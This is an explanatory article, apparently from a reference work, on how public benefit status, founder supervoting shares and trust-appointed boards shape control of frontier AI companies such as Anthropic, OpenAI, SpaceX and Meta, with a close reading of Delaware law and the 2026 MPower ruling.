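# Public benefit status, founder voting shares and board control at frontier AI companies

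## How a company is controlled, and why AI labs changed the usual rules

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Several of them have adopted unusual terms about who chooses their directors, whose votes count for more, and what purpose the directors must serve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted all three kinds of terms, and its shares have traded publicly on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a nonprofit foundation that appoints its directors. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, each have a founder who holds most of the voting power. Supporters of these terms want to stop investors from rushing a dangerous technology to market. Critics suspect that the terms let founders take the public's money without answering to the public. Each of the terms departs from an ordinary rule of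 American company law, so this section explains the ordinary rules first.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders put money into a corporation in exchange for shares. They elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and other officers to run the business day to day. The details vary by state, and Delaware matters most here because Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated there.

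Stockholders own a corporation but have limited say in how it is run. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires executives, according to the State of Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*. The legal textbook site Open Casebook states that shareholders do not run the business, although people like to think they do. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few very large steps, such as a merger or a sale of nearly all the company's assets, which the board must normally approve too. A stockholder who dislikes a price, a product or a launch date can complain, sell their shares, or vote for different directors at the next election.

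These rules are defaults, and a company can change many of them in its charter. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the document that founders file with the state to create the company. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, it must state the company's purpose ("any lawful act" will do) and, where there are several classes of share, the rights of each class. It may also limit the powers of the directors, of the stockholders, or of one class of stockholders, as long as the limit is lawful. Founders can therefore create a class of share whose holders alone elect certain directors, or give one director more votes than another. They can also make a charter term depend on an outside event, which lets them write a sunset clause that ends special voting rights after a set time or after an event such as a founder's departure.

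Directors also owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders, which means they must act for the benefit of those parties and not their own. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's best interests and forbids them to use their seats for private gain. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to review critically what management gives them. Delaware courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and a charter may free directors from paying damages for such a breach, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

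When a stockholder sues over a board's decision, the court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, took due care and acted in good faith, the judge will not reopen the decision, even if it turned out badly. *The Delaware Way* gives a practical reason for the rule. Sensible stockholders want directors to take honest risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take very few.

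The presumption weakens once directors or a controlling stockholder stand to gain personally. Directors must then generally show that the deal was entirely fair to the company. *The Delaware Way* describes this scrutiny as unavoidable in major transactions with a controlling stockholder, but section 144 of the Delaware Code is now less strict. A deal can be protected by the approval of either a properly empowered committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders, unless it takes the company private.

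Judges still intervene in disputes over founder control. Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, has blocked a stock restructuring meant to preserve the control of the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company (Law360, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*). Pension funds and other stockholders have sued Meta's directors in the same court over a plan for non-voting shares. They say the plan would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in stock while cementing his control (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*).

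### One decision: holding back a profitable model

Suppose an ordinary AI company, with one class of share and one vote per share, has trained a model that should earn several billion dollars in its first year. Its safety team finds that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, and the chief executive wants to delay its release for six months while engineers work on the problem.

The chief executive can probably decide alone whether to release a model. Delaware law does not reserve product launches for stockholders, so they cannot order a release by vote, and the board largely chooses how much to leave to its chief executive. The directors can also make the decision themselves. They may order the release over her objection, or order a delay that she opposes, and dismiss her if she refuses to carry it out.

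An angry stockholder can sue the directors for breach of their duties, but he will probably lose. The directors gain nothing personally from the delay, and they have read the safety team's findings. They can also argue that the delay protects the stockholders' financial interests, because a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital brings lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The business judgment rule protects a board that reasons this way.

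The directors might instead conclude that a rival will use the six months to take their customers for good, so that stockholders will lose money over any horizon, and still decide to wait in order to protect strangers who might come to harm. If the minutes of the meeting record that reasoning, the defence is much weaker, because ordinary directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. But few boards would write such minutes. Almost any precaution can be presented as good for the company in the long run, so the legal constraint on product decisions is looser than it sounds.

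Directors have less freedom when somebody offers to buy the whole company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duty by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. An AI company's directors could face the same choice over a buyer who intends to drop every safeguard.

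Changing the board is a more direct remedy for investors than a lawsuit. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote may remove any or all directors without giving a reason. Some companies slow this down with a staggered board, in which only a third of the directors face election each year. Stockholders then need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the board, and unless the charter provides otherwise, they can remove a director early only for cause. But KSL notes in *Who controls powerful AI?* that major American companies have largely moved in this century to electing every director annually, which makes boards quicker to respond to stockholders' demands.

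The new directors appoint a new chief executive, and she releases the model. If the directors have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest, the business judgment rule protects the release just as it protected the delay. Large investors may not need to replace the board, because a chief executive who expects them to win a vote may give way before anyone calls for one.

### Investors' money without investors' orders

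An ordinary board can put safety first only as long as its stockholders tolerate it. This limit matters for AI developers because they need a great deal of outside money, mostly for chips and data centres. In May 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, chiefly from Amazon and Google. By 30 June 2026 the total had reached $141.1 billion, according to the company's prospectus, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it listed on the stock market that June, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Meta had planned to sell $60 billion of new stock to help pay for its AI work, but CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that the sale must wait for the stockholders' case,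 which goes to trial in April 2027.

Anthropic's need for capital lies mostly in the future. At the end of June it held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent little of what investors gave it. But in an amended filing, the company put its obligations to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is more than six times all the capital it had raised by June, which makes it risky for the company to drive investors away.

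Yet Anthropic tells those same investors that its governance could produce decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to a filing quoted in The Straits Times's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For example, it might delay or abandon a business opportunity for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. An ordinary board would defend caution by arguing that it is profitable in the long run, but Anthropic gives up that argument by including long-term interests in its warning.

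Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, thought that Anthropic's duty to weigh a public benefit could lead some investors to discount the stock. The L.A. Times columnist objected that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run and must trust seven founders to do right by humanity.

Investors, employees and competitors can also put pressure on a company without a stockholder vote. OpenAI's board had no duty to increase profits when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but employees with valuable equity and investors campaigned for his return, and he was back within days. Nor can a charter remove pressure from competitors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked in the Boston 25 News article whether American developers would rethink their guardrails as less restrictive Chinese models gain ground.

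### Three devices, and who uses them

AI companies have changed the usual rules of company control in three ways. The first is to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public good that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' financial interests. The second is to give founders extra votes, so that they can outvote people who own far more of the company than they do. The third is to let a trust or foundation, instead of investors, choose some or all of the directors.

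Directors with a public benefit purpose could record honestly that they delayed the model to benefit people outside the company, and still defend that decision in court, but investors could vote them out the next spring. Extra votes protect whatever the founders want, so founders with a majority could keep those directors in office or replace them with people who would release the model at once.

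A separate body exercises control through the class of shares it holds. Where a class elects its own directors, section 141(k) allows only the holders of that class to remove them without cause. The body could therefore elect directors who would order a delay even against the chief executive's wishes. It would still have to act through those directors. Anthropic's trust, for example, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out.

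The table shows which devices each developer uses. Alphabet is Google's parent company. Former OpenAI executives started both Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. A company marked "Not checked" may or may not use the device.

The Anthropic row comes from the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and most of the OpenAI row comes from *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI had filed its prospectus only confidentially when Wehner (2026) wrote *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Zuckerberg's share of the votes comes from Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. The three "No (inferred)" entries, for SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, are based on a remark in Boston 25 News that all publicly traded PBCs are much smaller than Anthropic and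 OpenAI, a description that fits none of the three.

| Developer | Public benefit purpose | Extra votes for founders | Separate body that chooses directors | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes: one share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters | Yes: the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority | 26 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2025 | No public prospectus as of June 2026 | Yes: the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all directors | 19 November 2026; votes, 8 June 2026 |
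| SpaceX (with xAI) | No (inferred) | Yes: The Straits Times reports that its listing concentrated power with Elon Musk; share classes not checked | Not checked | September 2026; purpose, November 2026 |
| Meta | No (inferred) | Yes: Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes | Not checked | November 2026 |
| Alphabet | No (inferred) | Not checked | Not checked | November 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
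| Safe Superintelligence | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |

Shares with extra votes are the most familiar of the three devices. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Across all industries, 41% of companies that listed that year had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. There are still few listed PBCs, among them the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

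The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus included the trust but not the more familiar founder share, which the company added in a later draft. The deal lawyer who compared the drafts thinks the timing was sound because the terms were on the prospectus's cover before public investors had bought any shares, whereas Cloudflare's founders sought theirs seven years after their company went public.

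## What public benefit corporation status requires, and who can enforce it

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company now take that form. A PBC is in most respects an ordinary business that sells shares and seeks a profit. The form changes what directors must consider when they make a decision, and how a court treats them if a stockholder challenges that decision. It doesn't give anyone outside the company a vote or a right to sue.

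The rules take up only eight sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Under section 361, the rest of Delaware company law applies to a PBC except where those sections impose different requirements, so stockholders can still elect and remove directors in the usual way.

### What the company must state, weigh and report

A company becomes a PBC through its charter. Section 362 requires the charter's heading to state that the company is a PBC, and its statement of purpose to name at least one specific public benefit. The definition of a public benefit is broad, covering any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. For example, the insurer Lemonade promises insurance with charitable giving as a core feature, and Warby Parker promises products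 that promote eye health, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). The statute sets no minimum for the size of the benefit or the likelihood that the company will achieve it.

The balancing duty in Section 365(a) requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank these interests.

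In the earlier example of a profitable model that is good at breaking into computer networks, an ordinary board counts an attack on a hospital only as a future cost to stockholders, but a PBC's directors must count the harm to the hospital for its own sake. They must also count the billions of dollars that a delay would cost, and the statute does not specify how much money a given risk to a hospital is worth.

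The company must then account for itself to its stockholders. Every notice of a stockholder meeting must mention that the company is a PBC, and at least once every two years section 366 requires a statement on how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
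- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success;
- an assessment of that success.

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring them, so it can choose standards that are easy to meet. An AI developer could adopt the objective of careful release, measure it by the share of models that its staff tested before launch, and truthfully report 100%. Stockholders would learn little about whether the tests were any good. The law does not require an independent audit, as CNA points out, though some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices. Under section 366, a company's charter or bylaws may require it to issue statements more often, publish them, or use an outside standard, but they don't have to.

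Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* similarly complained that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Some of the company's pledges are easier to check. A public benefit fund is due to receive 5% or more of its stock, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Neither pledge concerns how carefully Anthropic builds or releases a model.

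### How the law protects directors

Section 365(b) gives directors a safe harbour that limits a judge's power to second-guess how they balance these interests. The law treats a director as having satisfied her duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The safe harbour protects directors who decide carefully, whether they delay a model or release it. Suppose the directors read the safety team's findings, ask for an estimate of the lost revenue, and discuss both. If they then delay the model for six months, they are protected even if the minutes record that the delay will leave stockholders poorer in both the short and the long term. If they release it on the planned date instead, they are also protected, provided that a person of sound judgment could have agreed with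 them.

Under Section 365(c), owning shares in the PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless the same holding would create one in an ordinary corporation. This matters at AI companies, where an executive on the board may have most of her wealth in the company's shares. She can vote to release a model and still count as disinterested, even if the release raises the value of her shares.

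The same subsection, 365(c), limits what a plaintiff can win. Many charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. A failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose if there was no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. So directors who never weighed the public benefit might still owe no damages. The same rule applies to whether the company may cover a director's legal costs.

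Anthropic has told investors in its filings that its board is shielded from liability when it makes informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests, CNA reports.

### Who may sue, and how many shares they need

The people whom the public benefit is meant to help cannot enforce it. Under section 365(b), a director has no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Anthropic's purpose mentions humanity, but a member of humanity cannot take its directors to court for neglecting it. The hospital in the example might sue the company under other law for the harm it suffered. It could not argue that the board struck the wrong balance. (OpenAI is a partial exception, because attorneys general can act through their authority over its nonprofit parent.)

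Only stockholders can bring a balancing claim. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

The $2 million threshold is lower than the 2 per cent threshold for any listed company worth more than $100 million. A Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, or 15,000 times the $2 million plaintiffs need. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Plaintiffs would need 40,000 shares if the price fell to $50, and 16,000 if it rose to $125.

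Several investors can pool their holdings to reach the threshold. Because it depends on shares and their market value rather than votes, the founders' extra votes do not make it harder for public stockholders to qualify. A pension fund or a well-funded campaign group could easily meet it. For OpenAI, whose shares are not listed, only the 2% test applies, so each $100 billion of the company's value adds $2 billion to the stake investors need in order to sue.

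The threshold in Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) applied only to derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Amendments in 2020 extended it to every action to enforce the balancing duty, including one that a stockholder brings in his own name. A plaintiff in a derivative suit must also meet the ordinary conditions for such suits, including having owned stock when the board did what he complains of. A campaigner therefore cannot buy 24,100 shares after reading about a reckless release and bring a derivative claim about it.

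Stockholders therefore need only a fairly small combined stake to bring a suit at Anthropic, but they have little reason to do so. If a group with exactly $2 million in shares won $1 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, the group's portion would be about $1,300. A suit to enforce the public benefit may well also seek to stop something profitable. If the plaintiffs blocked a launch and the stock fell by 5%, they would lose $100,000 after years of litigation. An investor motivated by financial returns is more likely to complain that the board sacrificed too much profit than that it sacrificed too little. The statute allows that complaint because the board must also weigh stockholders' financial interests.

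### The first ruling on the balancing duty

For 13 years directors had no court ruling on the statute to guide them. The online marketplace Etsy cited this legal uncertainty in 2017 as one reason for not converting to a PBC, according to CNA. The first decision came on 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the rescue of a student lender. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, Cook (2026) had to accept the plaintiffs' factual claims as true because the defendants had asked him to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence.

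MPower Financing lends to international students, and its public mission is to help them study in the United States. At the start of 2025 it was short of money, and its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January. Two investment funds, which already held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock, offered new financing on condition that they could convert the debt into shares. The conversion would give them nearly 85% of the company at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 a share at which MPower had raised money in 2021.

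The board appointed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal to consider it. They hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a less damaging offer. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a stockholder vote, but the committee approved the deal without one.

The plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the common stock, so section 367 did not bar their suit. They relied on the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, under which directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that directors of a PBC have no such duty. A rule that made price the only objective would contradict a statute that requires directors to balance price against other interests. He left open whether a court should still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than an ordinary business decision, and suggested that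 it might ask whether the directors' balancing fell within the range of reasonableness.

Directors of an AI company that is a PBC can now cite this part of the ruling when they reject a very high bid from a buyer who plans to drop every safeguard. They can also cite it if they accept a lower bid for worse reasons, so long as they are informed and disinterested.

Cook decided the case on the safe harbour. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were disinterested and admitted having no facts to show gross negligence. They objected that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned only the stockholders' financial interests. Cook reasoned that a plaintiff must address all the interests that PBC directors have to balance in order to show that they were uninformed under the stricter standard of review. The plaintiffs' complaint did not mention students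 or anyone else the lender affected.

The plaintiffs later argued in a brief that the committee had done no balancing, since the record showed none. Cook rejected this because they had raised it too late and had no facts to support it. The burden was on them to show that the directors had failed to balance. As stockholders, they could have demanded the company's books and records before suing, but they had not tried.

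The remaining question was whether any person of sound judgment could have approved the deal. Cook read those words as the old test for corporate waste, which a deal fails only if the company receives essentially nothing for what it gives up. MPower had received cash that it badly needed, so the deal passed.

The waste test compares what a company gave with what it received, which makes it poorly suited to an AI company's safety decisions. A reckless product launch would nearly always pass because it brings in revenue, however much it harmed other people. Abandoning a finished model might look worse, because the company gives up a great deal and receives no money in return. A court would presumably count progress toward the stated benefit as something of value, but Cook did not have to decide that in the MPower case.

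Lawyers who advise companies welcomed the result. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, concluded that a PBC board should have significant protection and flexibility if it acts on an informed, disinterested and rational basis. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm named on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another corporate law firm, cautioned that the form "is not a free pass" and advised directors to clearly document that they had considered the relevant interests.

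Based on the advice, a stronger case might begin with a stockholder demanding the board papers on a release. If they contained a revenue forecast but didn't mention safety, the stockholder could plead that the directors had not informed themselves about two of the interests they had to balance. Cook's reasoning leaves room for that claim. But a board with competent lawyers will make sure its papers discuss safety, and the court has given no sign that it would assess how persuasive that discussion was.

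The claim against the lenders also failed. The plaintiffs had accused the two funds of helping the directors breach their duties, but the safe harbour meant there had been no breach. An investor who pressed a PBC's board to hurry a model to market could use the same defence.

### What the purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI would rule out

If courts will rarely second-guess the balance, the wording of the benefit matters more. Anthropic's charter of May 2026 states that the company will "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's charter of October 2025 states that its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and lists conducting or funding AI research as one of the means. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people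 can. CNA quotes both texts.

Anthropic's stated purpose is an activity, developing and maintaining AI, with a standard for how to do it. OpenAI's is worded similarly, but it is an outcome for the world, which could come about through other developers' systems as well as its own.

The difference would matter if a board came to believe that nobody should build more powerful models. OpenAI could stop its own development, pay for outside research, and claim with some justification that it was still pursuing its mission. Anthropic could pause for a long time and maintain its existing models, but it would find it harder to stop development for good, because its stated public benefit, though written to make the company careful, is to develop advanced AI.

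Anthropic's wording constrains a reckless release slightly more than OpenAI's does. "Responsibly" describes conduct, and directors who launched a powerful model with no testing would struggle to call that responsible. Directors who tested the model, disliked the results and launched it anyway could argue that holding back would have left the field to a less careful rival. OpenAI's sentence contains no word about conduct, so its directors could defend either release by its expected effect on humanity. They might even argue that the product was not AGI.

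OpenAI's wording is stricter about who should benefit. Reserving the most capable systems for a single government or a few rich customers would be hard to reconcile with "all of humanity". Anthropic's directors could more easily argue that humanity gains in the long term if a responsible government gets such systems first. Neither purpose specifies a capability the company must not release, a test a model must pass or a customer the company must refuse.

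OpenAI's charter also requires its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues, CNA reports. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the other interests they must consider on every issue. If both boards faced the decision about the hacking model, only Anthropic's could properly cite the billions of dollars that a delay would cost.

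On paper, this makes OpenAI's charter the more demanding one. But an OpenAI director who wanted to release the model would hardly need to mention money, since she could argue that early release serves the mission by letting defenders find the weaknesses first. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance all three interests, so an unhappy investor might also challenge this charter term by arguing that a charter cannot tell directors to ignore one of them. Cook's opinion does not address such a clause.

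### Changing the purpose, or leaving the form

A PBC has to amend its charter to change its purpose, which makes the purpose harder to change than a slogan. Google printed "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were never legally binding, according to La Nación.

Anthropic has already changed the purpose stated in its charter. The 2021 version promised to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to State of Delaware documents that Zach Stein-Perlman shared online (Willison, 2026). Later versions replaced that phrase with a reference to the long term, which makes it easier to justify a costly delay today and harder for anyone to show within a few years that the company has failed.

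A company gives up public benefit status through the same kind of step. The board proposes an amendment deleting the public benefit provisions, the stockholders approve it, and the company files it with the state. Until 2020, section 363 imposed a special voting requirement. The section list in Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that it covered the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, and teaching materials from AALS (2021), the Association of American Law Schools, refer to its two-thirds vote.

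The 2020 amendments removed that requirement. Section 363 now only prevents nonprofit nonstock corporations from merging with PBCs. The ordinary rule for charter amendments applies instead, which requires a majority of the outstanding voting power unless the charter requires more. The difference between a majority and two-thirds is large at a company like Anthropic, where the founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

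Delaware's 2013 law creating PBCs gave objecting stockholders appraisal rights when a company made an amendment covered by the old section 363. They could ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it. The current section contains no such right.

The lower vote makes it easier to become a PBC as well as to stop being one. Veeva Systems, a software developer, listed its shares in 2013 as a conventional company and became a PBC in 2021. The easier exit may never matter at a company whose founders want to keep the status, unless control passes to people who do not. Anthropic's filing says that if someone who did not share its mission acquired the special stock that elects most of its directors, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to the Reuters story in The Standard. They would have to do so only while those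 provisions remain in the charter.

xAI shows how quietly a company can leave. Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under the law of Nevada, which has its own version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, from Nevada state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. It had made no public announcement. Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism*, written in late 2024 after a funding round that valued xAI at $50 billion, still described the company as a benefit corporation and asked whether investors had overlooked the risks of that structure. By then there was no such structure to overlook.

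A listed company could not drop its public benefit status quietly. If Anthropic were listed, it would have to tell its public stockholders about a charter amendment before they voted on it, and reporters would read the notice. Publicity might embarrass the board into keeping the status, but it gives the public no power to block the change.

### Are such purposes too vague to bind?

In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of the most economically important public benefit corporations and found most of the stated purposes too vague and aspirational to have legal force. If directors and judges can't tell what a purpose forbids, it does little to restrain the company. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon also argued that the form leaves control with stockholders, much as an ordinary corporation does.

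This criticism applies well to the stated purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each rules out some extreme conduct, such as abandoning AI for an unrelated business without amending the charter, but neither would settle an argument between an engineer who wants three more months of testing and a sales team that has promised the model to customers.

Defenders of the form can reply that its value lies in permitting sacrifice, which it was never meant to compel. A board can openly turn down a dangerous contract or an unsuitable buyer without pretending that the decision will eventually be profitable. The MPower ruling supports this reply, since Cook released the directors from the duty to seek the highest price without requiring them to produce any particular benefit. A vague purpose even helps, because it lets a cautious board act on risks that nobody foresaw when the charter was written.

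The reply is sound but limited, and it concedes the critics' main point. Permission helps only directors who already want to be careful. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The statute would then let the board put profit first, provided it makes an informed decision.

Existing law lets a company commit itself more firmly to its public benefit. Its charter could name specific conduct as part of that benefit, such as outside testing before any major release. It could treat a failure to balance the required interests as bad faith, which section 365(c) allows, and so expose directors to damages. It could also require an outside standard and a public report every year. Even then, only a stockholder could sue, and that stockholder would have to want the company to give up some profit.

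## How supervoting shares work at SpaceX, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab

Stockholders can still replace the directors of a company with public benefit status, so a founder who wants protection from stockholders needs votes. Supervoting shares give the founder more votes than their economic stake would. Companies that use them typically have two classes of common stock with the same claim on profits. The public buys shares with one vote each, and the founder keeps shares with ten or more.

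### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder holds a fraction f of a company's shares, and each of her shares carries k votes. Everyone else holds the remaining fraction, 1 − f, at one vote per share. She has kf votes for every 1 − f votes that the others have, so her fraction of the total is:

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

She has a majority of the votes when kf is greater than 1 − f, or equivalently when f is greater than 1 / (k + 1). With one vote per share, she needs more than half the shares. With ten, she needs more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%, and with 100 she needs about 1%.

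| Founder's fraction of the shares | Votes at 1 per share | Votes at 10 per share | Votes at 100 per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 96% |

The formula assumes the founder holds all the high-vote shares and none of the ordinary ones. If early investors hold some high-vote shares too, she needs a larger stake.

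### Dilution, the wedge and the sunset

When a company issues new one-vote shares, the other stockholders gain votes and the founder's number of votes stays the same. If a founder holds 20 million of a company's 100 million shares, and hers carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, she has 200 million of the 280 million votes, or 71%. If the company then sells 100 million new one-vote shares to pay for chips, her ownership falls to 10%, but she still has 53% of the votes. Selling another 20 million would reduce her to exactly half the votes, so the company can more than double its share count before she loses her majority.

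She would lose her majority much sooner by selling her own shares. High-vote shares usually convert into ordinary ones when their holder sells them to an outsider, so each share she sells reduces her votes by ten and adds one to the other shareholders' total. In the example, she would lose her majority after selling 11 million shares, a little over half her holding.

A company can avoid this dilution by raising money with non-voting shares. Lichtenberg explains that Anthropic instead fixed its founders' votes as a percentage, which new stock cannot dilute.

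The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the company's economic value. A founder with 10% of the shares and 53% of the votes has a wedge of 43 percentage points. The wider the wedge, the less of the cost of her decisions she bears. If a six-month delay to a model takes $10 billion off the company's value, she loses $1 billion and the other stockholders lose $9 billion. Caution therefore costs her less than it costs stockholders as a group, but so does a reckless project she favors.

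A sunset clause, which ends special voting rights after a set time or event, would close the wedge between a founder's voting power and ownership stake. In a proposal reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, Meta shareholders asked the board to move to one vote per share within seven years or another period it can justify. A sunset limits the damage if a careful founder grows careless or leaves the votes to careless heirs, but it hands the decision to investors even if the founder stays careful.

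### SpaceX: a chief executive who must agree to his own removal

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares that June. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Elon Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the listing, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares offered to them. SpaceX raised roughly $86 billion, which matches a sale that included those extra shares at the expected price of $135, so 82.3% is probably correct.

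The share counts and voting percentages in the same filing imply that Musk owns about 46% of the company, which is about 36 percentage points less than his share of the votes. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) had put his equity at approximately 42% and his votes at roughly 79%.

Dilution is no practical threat to Musk's voting control. SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, authorises about 36.1 billion Class A shares, nearly five times the number outstanding after the listing. If the company issued all of them and Musk sold none of his shares, he would still have about 57% of the votes.

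The charter also protects Musk's control of the board if he sells most of his stock. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. On the present board of eight, they elect five, and all stockholders together elect the other three. Musk owns 91.6% of Class B, and other holders own about 478 million Class B shares. He could outvote them with slightly more than 478 million Class B shares of his own, less than 4% of the company. If he sold the rest of his stock and the other holders kept their Class B shares, he would have about 22% of the votes on general matters but could still choose most of the board.

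The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to the right to elect 51% of SpaceX's directors in a letter to the company shortly before its listing. The council pointed out that this right is independent of the ten-to-one voting ratio and lasts as long as a single Class B share exists.

The charter also protects Musk's own jobs by providing that he serves as chairman and chief executive if he is willing. Removing him from either post, or from the board, requires a majority of the Class B votes in addition to any approval the board must give. He holds 91.6% of those votes, so nobody can remove him without his consent. This goes further than ordinary supervoting stock. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters that boards of companies with two share classes typically keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, even if the founder can steer the outcome through votes.

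Musk can remove the other four Class B directors at any time without giving a reason. The charter lets him do this by written consent, with no meeting or prior notice. SpaceX classes five of its eight directors as independent, but two of the five, Donald Harrison and Luke Nosek, hold Class B seats. Because one holder has more than half the votes for directors, SpaceX is a controlled company, and Nasdaq does not require it to have a majority of independent directors. SpaceX has used the controlled-company exemption to put a director it does not class as independent on the committee that handles pay and nominations.

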